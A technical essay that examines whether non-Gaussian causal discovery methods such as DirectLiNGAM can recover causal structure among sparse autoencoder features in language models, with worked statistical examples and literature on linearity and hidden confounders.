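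Correlations between features can also depend on how often the features fire. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measures how often features fire together with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to on-off values, and argues that changes in firing rates alone cannot move it. This is true for independent features, whose phi is always zero. But when one feature fires only where another does, phi depends on both rates, so a feature that fires on one prompt cannot have a phi above 0.30 with a feature that fires on ten. *MetaSAEs* avoids this problem by comparing SAEs with similar distributions of firing rates.

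### Adding prompts

More prompts would quickly improve the correlation filter. If one feature fires on 10% of prompts and another fires on 1%, all within that 10%, their correlation is 0.30 regardless of the number of prompts. That correlation would pass the Bonferroni threshold with about 230 prompts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used 500 prompts per language to validate language-specific features, so a set of 230 is practical.

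More prompts would not improve the score, because it depends on the firing rate rather than the number of firings. A feature that fires on 0.1% of prompts scores 0.085 even with unlimited data. More prompts also bring in features that had never fired before. Under the Zipf calculation, the number of one-off features rises from about 2,500 with 100 prompts to 4,200 with 1,000, and falls to about ten only with 10,000. A larger dictionary, with rarer features, would need even more prompts.

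### Using more tokens from each prompt

The last token is a small part of a prompt, so the investigator could also combine a feature's values over all tokens, for example by taking the maximum. This makes features fire on more prompts. A feature that fires independently on 0.6% of tokens would be active in 11% of 20-token prompts, 21% of 40-token prompts and 45% of 100-token prompts. If it had the same strength whenever it fired, its J would be 0.016, 0.0002 and 0.010 respectively. The same feature could move from near the top of the ranking to the bottom and back up as prompts got longer.

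Clavié and colleagues found that summing over tokens worked slightly better than taking the maximum for searching documents, and they suggest this is because the sum preserves repeated weak activations. For J, however, the sum mixes how strongly a feature fires with how often it fires and how long the prompt is.

Treating every token as a separate observation would turn 100 prompts of 50 tokens into 5,000 rows, but the average feature is again very rare at the token level, with a J of 0.081. The rows are also far from independent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text, and others stay active over long runs of tokens while the text remains on one subject.

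If a feature's activations on two tokens of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the standard formula for clustered samples implies that 5,000 tokens estimate the feature's average only as precisely as about 460 independent ones. The correlation test assumes independent rows, so its p-values would be far too small. Suppose two unrelated features fire on the same 20-token passage in one prompt and nowhere else. Their correlation is close to 1 and its p-value is practically zero, although the only evidence that they are related is a single passage.

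Correlations across tokens can still help group features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens of one prompt correlated above 0.9. They took the direction of each link from the order of the layers rather than inferring it from the data, and they tested the resulting groups by altering them in the model.

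## Independent noise and hidden common causes in a deterministic network

The LiNGAM tests need every variable to have its own independent disturbance, because an effect must contain some variation that its cause lacks. But a language model adds no noise, so the prompt determines every value in its row of the table.

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, call the requirement the distinct source assumption. Each variable needs a source with non-zero variance that directly affects no other variable. So no measured variable can be an exact function of other measured variables and hidden common causes. Every feature in a network violates this, because each is an exact function of the prompt, which is their common cause. The tests can work only if something else replaces the disturbances.

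### What could take the place of the disturbances

Variation among prompts is one possible source of independent noise. An investigator could write prompts from a template, choosing the substance, the language and the use of capitals independently. Early features that respond to different parts of the template would then vary independently. The parts of ordinary prompts don't vary this way, since prompts that mention a poison are also more likely to mention a dose. Even a template with ten parts supplies only ten independent sources of variation for thousands of features. A middle-layer feature that depends on the substance and the language has no independent source of its own.

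Features missing from the table are another possible source of independent noise, because their influence ends up in the residuals of the measured features. This influence would be an independent disturbance if each missing feature fed only one measured feature. But all later layers read from the same residual stream, so a missing feature can easily influence many measured ones and make their residuals dependent.

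The same problem affects the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector h that the SAE fails to reproduce. No feature represents the error, but it stays in the residual stream and later layers use it, so it is another input that later features share. It also comes from the same h as the SAE's features, so there is no reason to expect it to be independent of them.

The last candidate is the error of the linear fit. Suppose a later feature equals max(0, x₁), where x₁ is an internal signal distributed symmetrically around zero. The best straight line has slope 0.5 and leaves the residual |x₁|/2 minus its average. This residual is uncorrelated with x₁, but x₁ determines it completely. A full test of independence would therefore reject the hypothesis that x₁ is exogenous, even if nothing else in the table influences x₁.

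Yin and colleagues interpret their residuals as linearization error and do not rely on identifiability theorems, which give the conditions under which data determine a causal graph. Those theorems require independent noise, correctly specified linear equations and no hidden common causes. Yin and colleagues say that all three hold only approximately in a transformer, because of the residual stream, the reconstruction error and the nonlinearity of the layers. They instead take the direction of each connection from the order of computation and use regression only to decide which connections to keep. This gives up the theoretical guarantee but removes the need for non-Gaussian data. Anyone who knows the order of the layers can do the same, so a non-Gaussianity test is useful only if it provides something other than the direction between layers.

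Non-Gaussianity tests can still work in a deterministic network, because one cause can act as the disturbance for another. Let x₃ = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, non-Gaussian and of equal variance, and x₃ has no disturbance of its own. Regressing x₃ on x₁ leaves a residual of x₂, which is independent of x₁. Regressing x₁ on x₃ leaves a residual of (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is not independent of x₃. The independence criterion therefore correctly identifies x₁ and x₂, but not x₃, as upstream.

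Yang and colleagues develop a theory for cases like this. They replace the distinct source assumption with a weaker one, that an effect must contain at least one source that each of its direct causes lacks. They also derive the further conditions under which the graph is unique. However, their method starts with ICA or a similar technique, so 100 prompts are too few for it, as they are for the original LiNGAM method.

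### Exact copies

Even the weaker assumption fails if a later feature is a multiple of an earlier one, x₂ = cx₁. Regressing either feature on the other leaves a residual of zero, so τ is zero in both directions. Their non-Gaussianity scores are also equal, because standardization removes c. Yang and colleagues point out that one cannot infer the causal direction of such a pair from observations.

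The residual stream makes copies of features likely. If the layers in between write nothing along a feature's direction, the component along that direction reaches the later layer unchanged. An SAE trained on the later layer may then have a feature that responds to the same thing with nearly the same strength.

Near copies are also difficult, and the closer the copy, the more prompts the test needs. Suppose x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ = x₁ + e₂, where e₂ has variance 0.01 and both x₁ and e₂ are double-exponential. Then τ is zero in the causal direction and about 0.03 in the other, while the sampling error with 100 prompts is about 0.07. Even if e₂ met every assumption, the investigator would need about 2,500 prompts for the difference to reach two standard errors.

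Copies can also hide an influence on a third feature. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y exactly. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, removes the connection between two variables if they are independent once a third is known. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, and once Y is known, X adds none, so the algorithm disconnects both from Z. If X were a poison feature in layer 5, Y its copy in layer 12 and Z a refusal feature, the algorithm would disconnect the refusal feature from both of its causes.

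EggFinder would choose arbitrarily between two copies, as it does between one-off features on the same prompt. The investigator can group features that are almost perfectly correlated and use the layer order to keep only the earliest one in each group. But this would also merge unrelated one-off features that share a prompt.

### A common cause outside the table

Hidden common causes can produce a wrong answer even when every feature has a disturbance of its own. Let s be a property of the prompt that the table does not include, such as how dangerous the request is, and let

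f₁ = s + e₁
f₂ = s + e₂.

Neither feature influences the other. Assume that s, e₁ and e₂ are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moments m_s, m₁ and m₂. The averages needed for τ, which compares two estimates of the same slope, are

E(f₁³f₂) = m_s + 3
E(f₁²) = 2
E(f₁⁴) = m_s + 6 + m₁
E(f₁f₂) = 1,

and therefore

τ(f₁→f₂) = 2(m_s + 3) − (m_s + 6 + m₁) = m_s − m₁.

By the same calculation, τ(f₂→f₁) = m_s − m₂. If the fourth moments of s, e₁ and e₂ are 6, 4 and 3, then τ(f₁→f₂) = 2 and τ(f₂→f₁) = 3. A rule that picks the feature with the smallest value would call f₁ exogenous and place it before f₂, only because e₁ has heavier tails than e₂. If s were in the table, τ would be zero from s to each feature, and the same rule would correctly pick s.

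Wang and Drton argue that τ is conservative because it "does not mistakenly certify causal direction when confounding is present". They show that, under a slightly stronger faithfulness condition, common causes make τ non-zero for generic moments. The example agrees, since its values of τ, 2 and 3, are both non-zero. A procedure that accepted only values close to zero would return no exogenous feature, which is the right result when s is missing.

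But their algorithm chooses the variable with the lowest score without such a threshold. That is reasonable if the table contains every common cause, because at least one remaining variable then has a true score of zero. Wang and Drton (2020) point out in *Causal Discovery with Unobserved Confounding and Non-Gaussian Data* that there may be no such variable if common causes are missing. The algorithm still chooses a variable in that case, whereas with a threshold it could choose none. EggFinder has the same problem.

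Abstaining also requires many prompts. After f₁ and f₂ are rescaled to variance 1, the values 2 and 3 become 0.25 and 0.375. If s is double-exponential, the sampling error with 100 prompts is more than 0.5, so neither value would be distinguishable from zero. The value 0.25 would reach two standard errors only with more than 2,000 prompts.

Wang and Drton applied their algorithm to the daily share returns of 442 companies, although they thought the data probably left out some common causes. For 2016 and 2017, utilities came near the top of the ranking. They suggest this may reflect interest rates, because investors treat utility shares as a substitute for bonds. Real estate and finance, which are also sensitive to interest rates, ranked high too. If so, utilities ranked high because they closely track a hidden cause, and pushing up utility shares would not have moved the rest of the market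 the way a change in interest rates would. Similarly, a top-ranked feature in a language model could detect dangerous requests well without affecting refusals at all.

In principle, nothing inside a network has to stay hidden, because the investigator can record earlier layers and add their features to the table. But each layer adds thousands of features, while the number of prompts stays the same.

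### Features of the same layer

The example applies to any two features from one layer at one token position. Neither feature can cause the other, so any dependence between them comes from h or from the SAE. If a method classifies one as exogenous and the other as an effect, the difference can only reflect how they respond to their shared inputs.

There are also too few inputs for every feature to have its own independent disturbance. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) used an SAE with 65,536 features on Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Before the SAE sets most features to zero, each feature is a weighted sum of the same 2,304 numbers plus a constant. At most 2,304 of these sums can be linearly independent, so the features can't have 65,536 independent disturbances. Setting features to zero changes their distributions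 but adds no new source of variation.

The simplest precaution is to skip all comparisons within a layer at one token position. Between layers, the order already fixes the direction of influence, so τ can be used to check for other problems. If v is a feature in an early layer and u is one in a later layer, u cannot influence v. If v influences u linearly and they have no common cause, τ(v→u) is zero. A value clearly different from zero would then indicate either a hidden common cause or a nonlinear effect, in which case the correlation between v and u could be a poor estimate of what changing v would do.

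### Dependence that the SAE creates

Some of the dependence between features comes from the SAE rather than the language model. In an SAE that keeps only the largest values, such as the top 20 in Miller and colleagues' SAE, whether a feature is on depends on the values of the others. Suppose that on 20 of 100 prompts, the same 19 features are always the largest, and the 20th is feature A on ten prompts and feature B on the other ten. Within these 20 prompts, A and B have a correlation of −1. If both are off on the other 80, their correlation across all 100 is only −0.11, too weak for the correlation filter to detect.

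This competition can look causal in an experiment, although the language model contains no step in which A suppresses B. If the investigator subtracts A's contribution from the activations and reruns the SAE, B may switch on.

Feature splitting is a second source of dependence. A larger dictionary often divides one broad feature into several narrow ones, such as a poison feature into one for plants and one for household chemicals. Suppose a broad feature fires at constant strength on 20 of 100 prompts, and splits into two narrow features that each fire on ten of those 20. The non-Gaussianity score J is 0.0007 for the broad feature and 0.021 for each narrow one. Training a larger SAE could raise the score thirtyfold without any change to the language model. No dictionary is obviously the correct one, since Joshi and colleagues stress that features can be interpretable without being unique.

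The third source is overlap between the directions that features read from, and it can mislead a threshold as well as a ranking. Let a and b be two independent, non-Gaussian components of h, each with variance 1. Suppose one feature reads a alone and another reads a mixture:

f₁ = a
f₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b.

Since f₂ = 0.6f₁ + 0.8b, the pair satisfies every LiNGAM assumption, with 0.8b as the disturbance of f₂. τ is exactly zero from f₁ to f₂, and −0.32 in the other direction if a and b are double-exponential. Even with unlimited data, the test would produce an arrow from f₁ to f₂ with strength 0.6, although no such arrow exists because both features belong to the same layer.

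Wang and Drton's guarantee covers only generic cases, and this is one of the exceptions. The component a is a common cause of both features, and f₁ is an exact copy of it, with no disturbance of its own. This would be an unlikely coincidence in most applications, but in an SAE it happens whenever one feature isolates a component that another partially picks up.

Training can reduce the overlap. Miller and colleagues added a penalty on overlap between the directions along which features write to the residual stream. Overlap fell as the penalty increased, and accuracy on a test of school mathematics did not change significantly. Some overlap is unavoidable with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, but the minimum root-mean-square cosine between pairs of directions, given by the Welch bound, is only about 0.02.

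This only partly solves the causal problem. The penalty applies to the directions that features write along, while the example above depends on the directions they read from. Features with perpendicular directions can still be dependent if the corresponding components of h vary together. Miller and colleagues also adjusted the language model to work with the new SAE, so the result describes a slightly different network from the original.

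### LiNGAM variants that allow hidden causes

Several variants of LiNGAM drop the assumption of no hidden common causes. *GroupLiNGAM* (Kawahara, Bollen and colleagues, 2010) reports that one early variant needed the number of hidden variables in advance, and that its creators tested it on only two or three observed variables. The paper's method groups variables that share a hidden common cause into a block, and orders the blocks but not the variables within them. An exhaustive search is practical for up to about 15 variables. For more variables, an approximate version combines the results from random subsets.

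In a network, the obvious blocks are the layers, whose order the investigator already knows. GroupLiNGAM also requires the disturbances in different blocks to be independent, which is doubtful when the same prompt influences every layer.

BANG, Wang and Drton's method for data with hidden causes, does not require the number of hidden variables as input and allows their effects to be nonlinear. It recovers the exact graph if two variables with a hidden common cause never influence each other directly. But in a language model, features with a hidden common cause often do influence each other directly. For example, a feature for poisons may influence a later feature for harmful requests, while the rest of the prompt influences both.

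Newer methods can handle that arrangement. *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (Schkoda, Robeva and Drton, 2024) uses cumulants, which are combinations of moments chosen so that the cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants. For a variable with mean zero, the third cumulant is the third moment, and the fourth is the fourth moment minus that of a Gaussian with the same variance. For each candidate cause in a pair, the method arranges the joint cumulants in a matrix and finds its rank, the number of linearly independent rows.

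The earlier example with f₁ and f₂ shows how this works. Suppose s, e₁ and e₂ also have third moments of 2, 1 and 1. The matrices with f₁ and f₂ as the candidate cause are

| f₁ as candidate | f₂ as candidate |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

The second and third columns of each matrix are identical, so each has rank 2. With one hidden cause, the second matrix would generically have rank 3 if f₁ influenced f₂, and the first would if f₂ influenced f₁. The method therefore gives the correct result, that there is a hidden cause and neither feature influences the other, whereas choosing the feature with the smallest τ had given f₁.

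When one variable influences another, the size of the effect may remain ambiguous. Schkoda and colleagues show that a hidden cause and a disturbance can exchange roles without changing the distribution of the data. Suppose x₁ = L + e₁ and x₂ = 0.5x₁ − L + e₂, where L is hidden. Substituting L = x₁ − e₁ gives x₂ = −0.5x₁ + e₁ + e₂, which has the same form with e₁ as the hidden cause. In both versions x₁ comes first, but raising x₁ increases x₂ in the first and decreases it in the second. An investigator who wants to know whether a feature promotes or suppresses refusals would still have to intervene on it.

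The method also needs far more than 100 prompts. The more hidden causes a pair of variables shares, the higher the order of the cumulants it requires. *Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (Cai and Hara, 2026) gives a formula by which one hidden cause requires cumulants up to the fourth order and ten require cumulants up to the sixteenth. Two features of a language model could easily have more than ten properties of the prompt as shared causes. In a sample of 100 prompts, an average of sixteenth powers depends almost entirely on the one or two largest values.

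Cai and Hara improve on the method of Schkoda and colleagues and test both on three small graphs with 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations. Their method recovered the graphs more often as the sample grew, but they warn that it can perform poorly on small or noisy samples. They also applied it to four proteins from a data set of 7,467 samples. Compared with a reference network based on biological knowledge, it found one extra arrow between the proteins and too many arrows from hidden causes. ParceLiNGAM, an older method in the same comparison, failed to detect the hidden causes.

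### Testing whether the model fits

An investigator could also test the linear model before trusting its results. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, derive such a test from second and third moments. For p variables, they build a matrix with p + 1 rows. The first row contains the covariances, and each other row contains the third moments involving one particular variable. If the equations are linear and there are no hidden common causes, the rank of this matrix is at most p. The test rejects the model when the data make a higher rank likely. A related test uses higher moments to allow for a given number of hidden causes.

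They simulated 1,000 observations for two and four variables and 8,000 for 20. With 20 variables, the fastest version took about 13 minutes per data set, and they consider it usable for around 30 variables.

On a table with more features than prompts, the test could never reject a model without hidden causes, however badly the model described the network. The test checks the rank of a matrix. Each prompt contributes one list of products of its feature values, and every row of the matrix is a weighted sum of these lists. With 100 prompts, the rank is at most 100, far below the model's limit of 16,384.

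Testing a smaller group of features avoids this problem, but the test may miss strong common causes. When Schkoda and Drton added a hidden cause to their simulated data, the test became less likely to detect it as the cause's influence grew very large. They believe this happens because the hidden cause then dominates the disturbances, so the data look as if they had a single source. Features that all respond strongly to the same property of the prompt would produce that pattern. With four features and 1,000 prompts, a rejection would be good evidence against the linear model, but a pass would not rule out a shared cause.

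## Linearity and loops in a transformer's features

LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a disturbance, and that no variable causes itself, either directly or through other variables. A transformer satisfies the second assumption exactly within one pass over a fixed text. How closely it satisfies the first depends on the operations between one feature and the next.

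### From one feature to the next

Suppose feature A is in layer 5 and feature B is in layer 12. A's contribution to the residual stream is its value times a fixed direction, and the stream adds contributions together. Both steps are linear, but the steps that follow are nonlinear.

Before each attention block and each MLP, the model normalizes the residual vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so every feature slightly changes the effect of every other feature. If A adds a component as long as the rest of the vector and at right angles to it, the total length grows by a factor of √2, and normalization shrinks every other signal by 29%. Prompts written from one template probably produce vectors of similar length at the same token, which would make the divisor nearly constant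 and normalization close to linear.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant throughout the GPT-2 models, one normalization at a time, and trained the models further between replacements. The largest model's loss rose by only about 0.03. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports losses in the same range with a gradual method that keeps the final normalization. GPT-2 can therefore learn to work without this nonlinearity, but the original models use it. When Baroni and colleagues treated the final divisor in the original GPT-2 Small as fixed, their estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the output were off by 49% of the average effect. Attribution patching was not significantly more accurate in the models without LayerNorm, so most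 of its errors in GPT-2 probably have other causes.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads at the current and earlier tokens. If the weights are fixed, the output is linear in the features the head reads, but the weights depend on features too. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write the score behind each weight as a sum of products of a feature at the current token and a feature at the token the head might read. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights on the others.

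In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and must later continue it after the word "Aunt". A feature for names of aunts and uncles helps certain attention heads attend to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed that feature's influence on where these heads attended, the model predicted common aunt names instead. Attention is close to linear only if the heads attend to the same tokens with similar weights on every prompt, which is more likely when a template keeps the words in fixed positions.

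The last step is B's own threshold, below which the SAE sets B to zero. This step is linear on a set of prompts that all activate B. If B is active on only 10% of prompts, a straight line has to fit both the 90% where small changes in B's input have no effect and the 10% where they change B by the same amount. Narrowing the prompt set helps only if B is active on the prompts that remain.

### How well linear maps predict later activations

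The MLPs between A and B are the part whose linearity is hardest to judge from design. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output and measured how much of the output's variance the map explained on new text. In GPT-2, the map explained 99.6% of the variance for the third block and 22% for the ninth. Pythia-160m, which has the same size and activation function, had a very different pattern across its blocks. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the map explained only 4 to 7%.

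A linear map can explain most of the total variance in a block's output and still predict many of its entries poorly. In the third block of GPT-2, nearly all the variance lay along one direction, and the map explained only 16% of the variance in the median entry of the output vector. When Whipp added a small set of products of inputs to the linear maps, the explained share rose by less than one percentage point in the median block. Regression with pairwise products would therefore probably leave most of the nonlinearity unexplained.

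Replacing part of a model with a linear map can also do little harm when the fit is poor, or a lot when it is good. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced one MLP at a time with a linear map and measured the rise in perplexity (higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well). Depending on the layer, perplexity rose by 0.38 to 3.7% in GPT-2 Large and by 1.9 to 513% in Pythia-2.8B. In Whipp's tests, the first block of llama-160m was 96% linear by variance, yet replacing it raised perplexity from about 41 to 117.

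Choosing prompts by their vocabulary would not make the MLPs more linear. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need a nonlinear MLP in one layer of GPT-2 Medium. Of the 149 that appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to retest, only 47 still seemed to need one. The need for nonlinearity depended mostly on context. Choosing prompts from a narrow range of contexts might help, since a smooth function is closer to linear over a small range of inputs, but Whipp and Balogh both used broad collections of text and did not test this.

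Two studies measured linearity between SAE features more directly. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) placed one SAE before an MLP and another after it. They lowered an active feature before the MLP by 1 (the median value was 2.5) and recorded the change in an active feature after it. For 97.7% of pairs, the slope at the starting point predicted the size of the change almost exactly. Their training method made responses somewhat more linear than ordinary SAE training did. The experiment changed one feature on one token and held the rest fixed, so it does not show that the slope would be the same on another prompt.

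In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted linear maps from the residual stream in one layer to the residual stream at the same token in a later layer. They checked how well the maps predicted the component along each later feature's direction, before any threshold. The maps explained more than 95% of the variance for many features over one or four layers, but for fewer features over longer distances. They tested a single model and left out influences from other tokens.

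Many of these predictable features are probably near copies of earlier ones. The tests struggle to tell which of two near copies comes first, so linearity probably hinders the tests as well as helping them.

### Two effects that the correlation filter misses

EggFinder removes an effect only if it is correlated with one of the picks. A nonlinear effect may be uncorrelated with its causes.

Suppose an investigator writes equal numbers of prompts asking how to disable a bomb, install a bomb, disable a burglar alarm, and install a burglar alarm. Feature a is 1 for "disable" and 0 for "install", and feature b is 1 for a bomb and 0 for an alarm. The harmful requests are to disable an alarm and to install a bomb. A later feature c that detects harm is therefore 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, so c = a XOR b.

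| a | b | c | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Whether a is 0 or 1, c is 1 half the time, so a and c are uncorrelated, as are b and c. All three features fire on half the prompts and have a J of 0.010. EggFinder would return all three as exogenous, although a and b together determine c.

A better measure of pairwise dependence would not help, because c is independent of a and of b taken separately. Even a method that tested all three features together could not determine the causal direction, since a = b XOR c and b = a XOR c are equally true. Only the layer order or an intervention can show that c is the effect.

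The balanced template partly causes this. If only 30% of the prompts were about bombs, a and c would have a correlation of 0.4, while b and c would still be uncorrelated. Choosing the parts of a prompt independently and in equal numbers makes early features vary independently, as the tests require, but it can also hide the effects of their combinations.

The second example needs only one cause. Let x₁ be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let x₂ be 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise. x₁ might track how old a user seems, with x₂ responding to teenagers but not to children or adults. The averages are E(x₁) = 1, E(x₂) = 1/3 and E(x₁x₂) = 1/3, so the covariance is

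1/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 0.

J is 0.0035 for x₁ and 0.0043 for x₂, so EggFinder would pick x₂, the effect, first and then keep x₁, the cause, as a second exogenous variable. τ is also zero in both directions, because the two values of x₁ on either side of its mean cancel. A full test of independence would detect that the features are related, but LiNGAM's criterion would then reject both x₁ and x₂.

### Fitting curves instead of lines

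Nonlinear additive-noise methods replace the weighted sum with an arbitrary function, x₂ = f(x₁) + e, where the disturbance e is still independent of the cause x₁. To compare the two directions, an investigator fits a flexible curve each way and tests whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. In most nonlinear cases they are independent only in the causal direction, even if the disturbance is Gaussian.

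In the age example, the function f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 0 predicts x₂ from x₁ with no remainder. When predicting x₁ from x₂, the best prediction is 1 whatever the value of x₂. The remainder is always 0 when x₂ = 1 and is either −1 or 1 when x₂ = 0, so it depends on x₂. The method therefore correctly identifies x₁ as the cause.

These methods need more observations because they estimate a whole function instead of a slope. With ten causes that are each on or off, a linear model has 11 coefficients, while an unrestricted function has 1,024 values. Rare features make this worse because two of them are seldom active on the same prompt, so there is little evidence about their joint effect. Searching for effects like XOR also requires checking every pair of possible causes.

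The SAE applies its threshold after the causes and the disturbance have been added together, so the disturbance disappears from the feature's activation whenever the feature is off. The residual then depends on the cause even when the regression is fitted in the correct causal direction, so the additive-noise model is wrong no matter how flexible the curve is.

Yin and colleagues tried a nonlinear version of their regression method on 17 tasks, mostly with small artificial transformers whose true connections were known. The average number of wrong or missing connections fell from 3.16 to 2.84, but the nonlinear version took 3.7 times as long. Both versions were given the order of the components, so these figures measure only how well they chose the connections.

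### Linear on one prompt

Another approach changes the model instead of the statistics. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a linear version of a language model's computation for one prompt at a time. They do this in three steps:

1. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, whose features add directly to the MLP outputs.
2. They record the attention weights and normalization divisors on the prompt and hold them fixed.
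3. They add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders miss, so that the final output matches the original.

Before the threshold is applied, the input to each feature is then an exact sum of each earlier feature's value times a weight, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens and the added-back errors. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) earlier used SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2 Small for a similar purpose.

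The linear model relating features is exact on each prompt, but it differs between prompts because the weights between features depend on the prompt's attention weights and normalization divisors. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but not far from it.

Suppose the only path from A to B runs through one attention head, which adds 2 × attention × A to B's input. If the attention weight is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the others, A's effect per unit is 1.8 on the first half and 0.2 on the second. A regression over all the prompts estimates 1.0, which is wrong for every prompt. The residual is 0.8A on the first half and −0.8A on the second, so its spread depends on A. A full test of independence would therefore reject A as exogenous, even if A had no causes in the table.

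τ copes better with this case. As long as A does not affect the attention weight, the remainder averages zero at every value of A, so τ(A→B) is also zero. If A also attracts attention, its effect per unit grows with A, the relationship becomes a curve, and τ is usually no longer zero.

An investigator could avoid statistics and read the weights from the linear version of the model for each prompt. This gives the direct effects for that prompt, but it does not explain why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues found that interference between features often makes the weights that stay the same across prompts harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts.

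### Where loops come from

Within one pass, a feature receives input only from earlier layers and from the same or earlier tokens, which rules out loops.

Averaging each feature over the tokens of a fixed text creates no loops, since every influence still runs from an earlier layer to a later one. But averaging a feature with its near copies in other layers can create a loop. If A in layer 5 influences B in layer 8, and B influences A's copy in layer 12, then the average of A and its copy is both a cause and an effect of B.

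Generated text creates loops more often. When a model writes a reply, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so a late layer at one token influences an early layer at the next. Suppose E is an early feature active on words of apology, and L is a late feature that makes such a word more likely to come next. Over three tokens of a reply, a simplified linear model is

E₁ = e₁, L₁ = 0.5E₁ + u₁
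E₂ = 0.5L₁ + e₂, L₂ = 0.5E₂ + u₂
E₃ = 0.5L₂ + e₃, L₃ = 0.5E₃ + u₃,

where the e and u terms are independent disturbances. With six separate columns, the graph is the chain E₁ → L₁ → E₂ → L₂ → E₃ → L₃, which has no loop. Averaging each feature over the three tokens gives

mean L = 0.5 × mean E + mean u
mean E = 0.5 × mean L + mean e − L₃/6.

Each average now depends on the other. The last term appears only because L₃ has no later token to influence, and it becomes negligible in a long reply. Both averages contain u₁, u₂ and all three e terms, so neither is exogenous and no causal order is correct. EggFinder and DirectLiNGAM would still put one of them first. This can happen with data like Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's averages over the tokens of a reply.

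If the model samples its tokens, the reply also contains real noise, which a single pass lacks. But each random choice affects every early feature at the next token, so it acts as a common cause rather than a separate disturbance for each feature.

If the model is run again on a saved reply, the data still contain the loop, because the tokens depend on the features that produced them. But an experiment on that run has no loop. Changing L₁ would leave the saved second token as it was, so the experiment would not measure L₁'s effect on E₂. The investigator can avoid loops by restricting the table to the prompt's own tokens, or by keeping each token of the reply in a separate column, though this adds columns.

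### What the layer order leaves to find

A non-Gaussianity test is mainly useful for finding causal direction, but in a transformer it can rarely find a direction that isn't already known. On a fixed text, the order of the layers already determines the direction. When features are averaged over generated text, influence may run both ways, which would violate the test's assumption that there are no loops.

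Yin and colleagues cite evidence that some causal discovery methods find the right order in simulated data only because the variances in that data follow the causal order. Their own method avoids this problem because it fixes the known order in advance.

The remaining task is to find which earlier features matter. With 16,384 features per layer, a feature in layer 12 has about 180,000 possible causes in the 11 layers before it, and a lasso regression on 100 prompts can select at most 100 of them. Yin and colleagues argue that a real influence generically has a non-zero linear coefficient. The device and age examples are exceptions, and balanced prompt sets make such exceptions more likely.

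The search also relies on each feature having few important causes, which may not be true. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (*The Local Interaction Basis*, 2024) looked for directions in activation space that interact sparsely between layers. Their method worked on two small networks trained for arithmetic and image recognition, but in GPT-2 Small and a tiny story-writing model the interactions were still relatively dense. Farnik and colleagues obtained much sparser connections than ordinary SAEs have, but only by penalizing the connections during training.

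## What graph learning and interventions have shown on network features

Nobody appears to have published a test of EggFinder, DirectLiNGAM or a similar method on the SAE features of a language model. The nearest studies use non-Gaussianity for another purpose or learn a graph of features without it. Others alter the features and measure what changes, without learning a graph.

### Non-Gaussianity in language models so far

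*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2025) presents the closest match, an algorithm called CREATOR for finding causes that are not measured directly. It assumes that a few hidden variables follow linear structural equations with non-Gaussian disturbances, and that every observed number is a weighted sum of those variables. It also needs several data sets that share one causal graph but differ in the strengths of the arrows. To find a first cause, it runs independent component analysis (ICA) on each data set to get candidate directions, then applies DirectLiNGAM's criterion to them instead of to measured variables. It keeps the direction with the least dependence across all the data sets, subtracts its influence and repeats the search.

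Chen and colleagues tried CREATOR on the last hidden states of six language models as they read news stories, fairy tales and plain texts. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending. Common sense suggests that the background influences the other two parts and that the condition influences the ending. CREATOR recovered all three arrows in three of the six models and 15 of the 18 arrows overall, while an older method recovered 8. Putting the three parts in a random order would give all three arrows one time in six. If the models were independent trials, at least three of the six would succeed by chance about 6% of the time, but they are not independent because they read the same stories.

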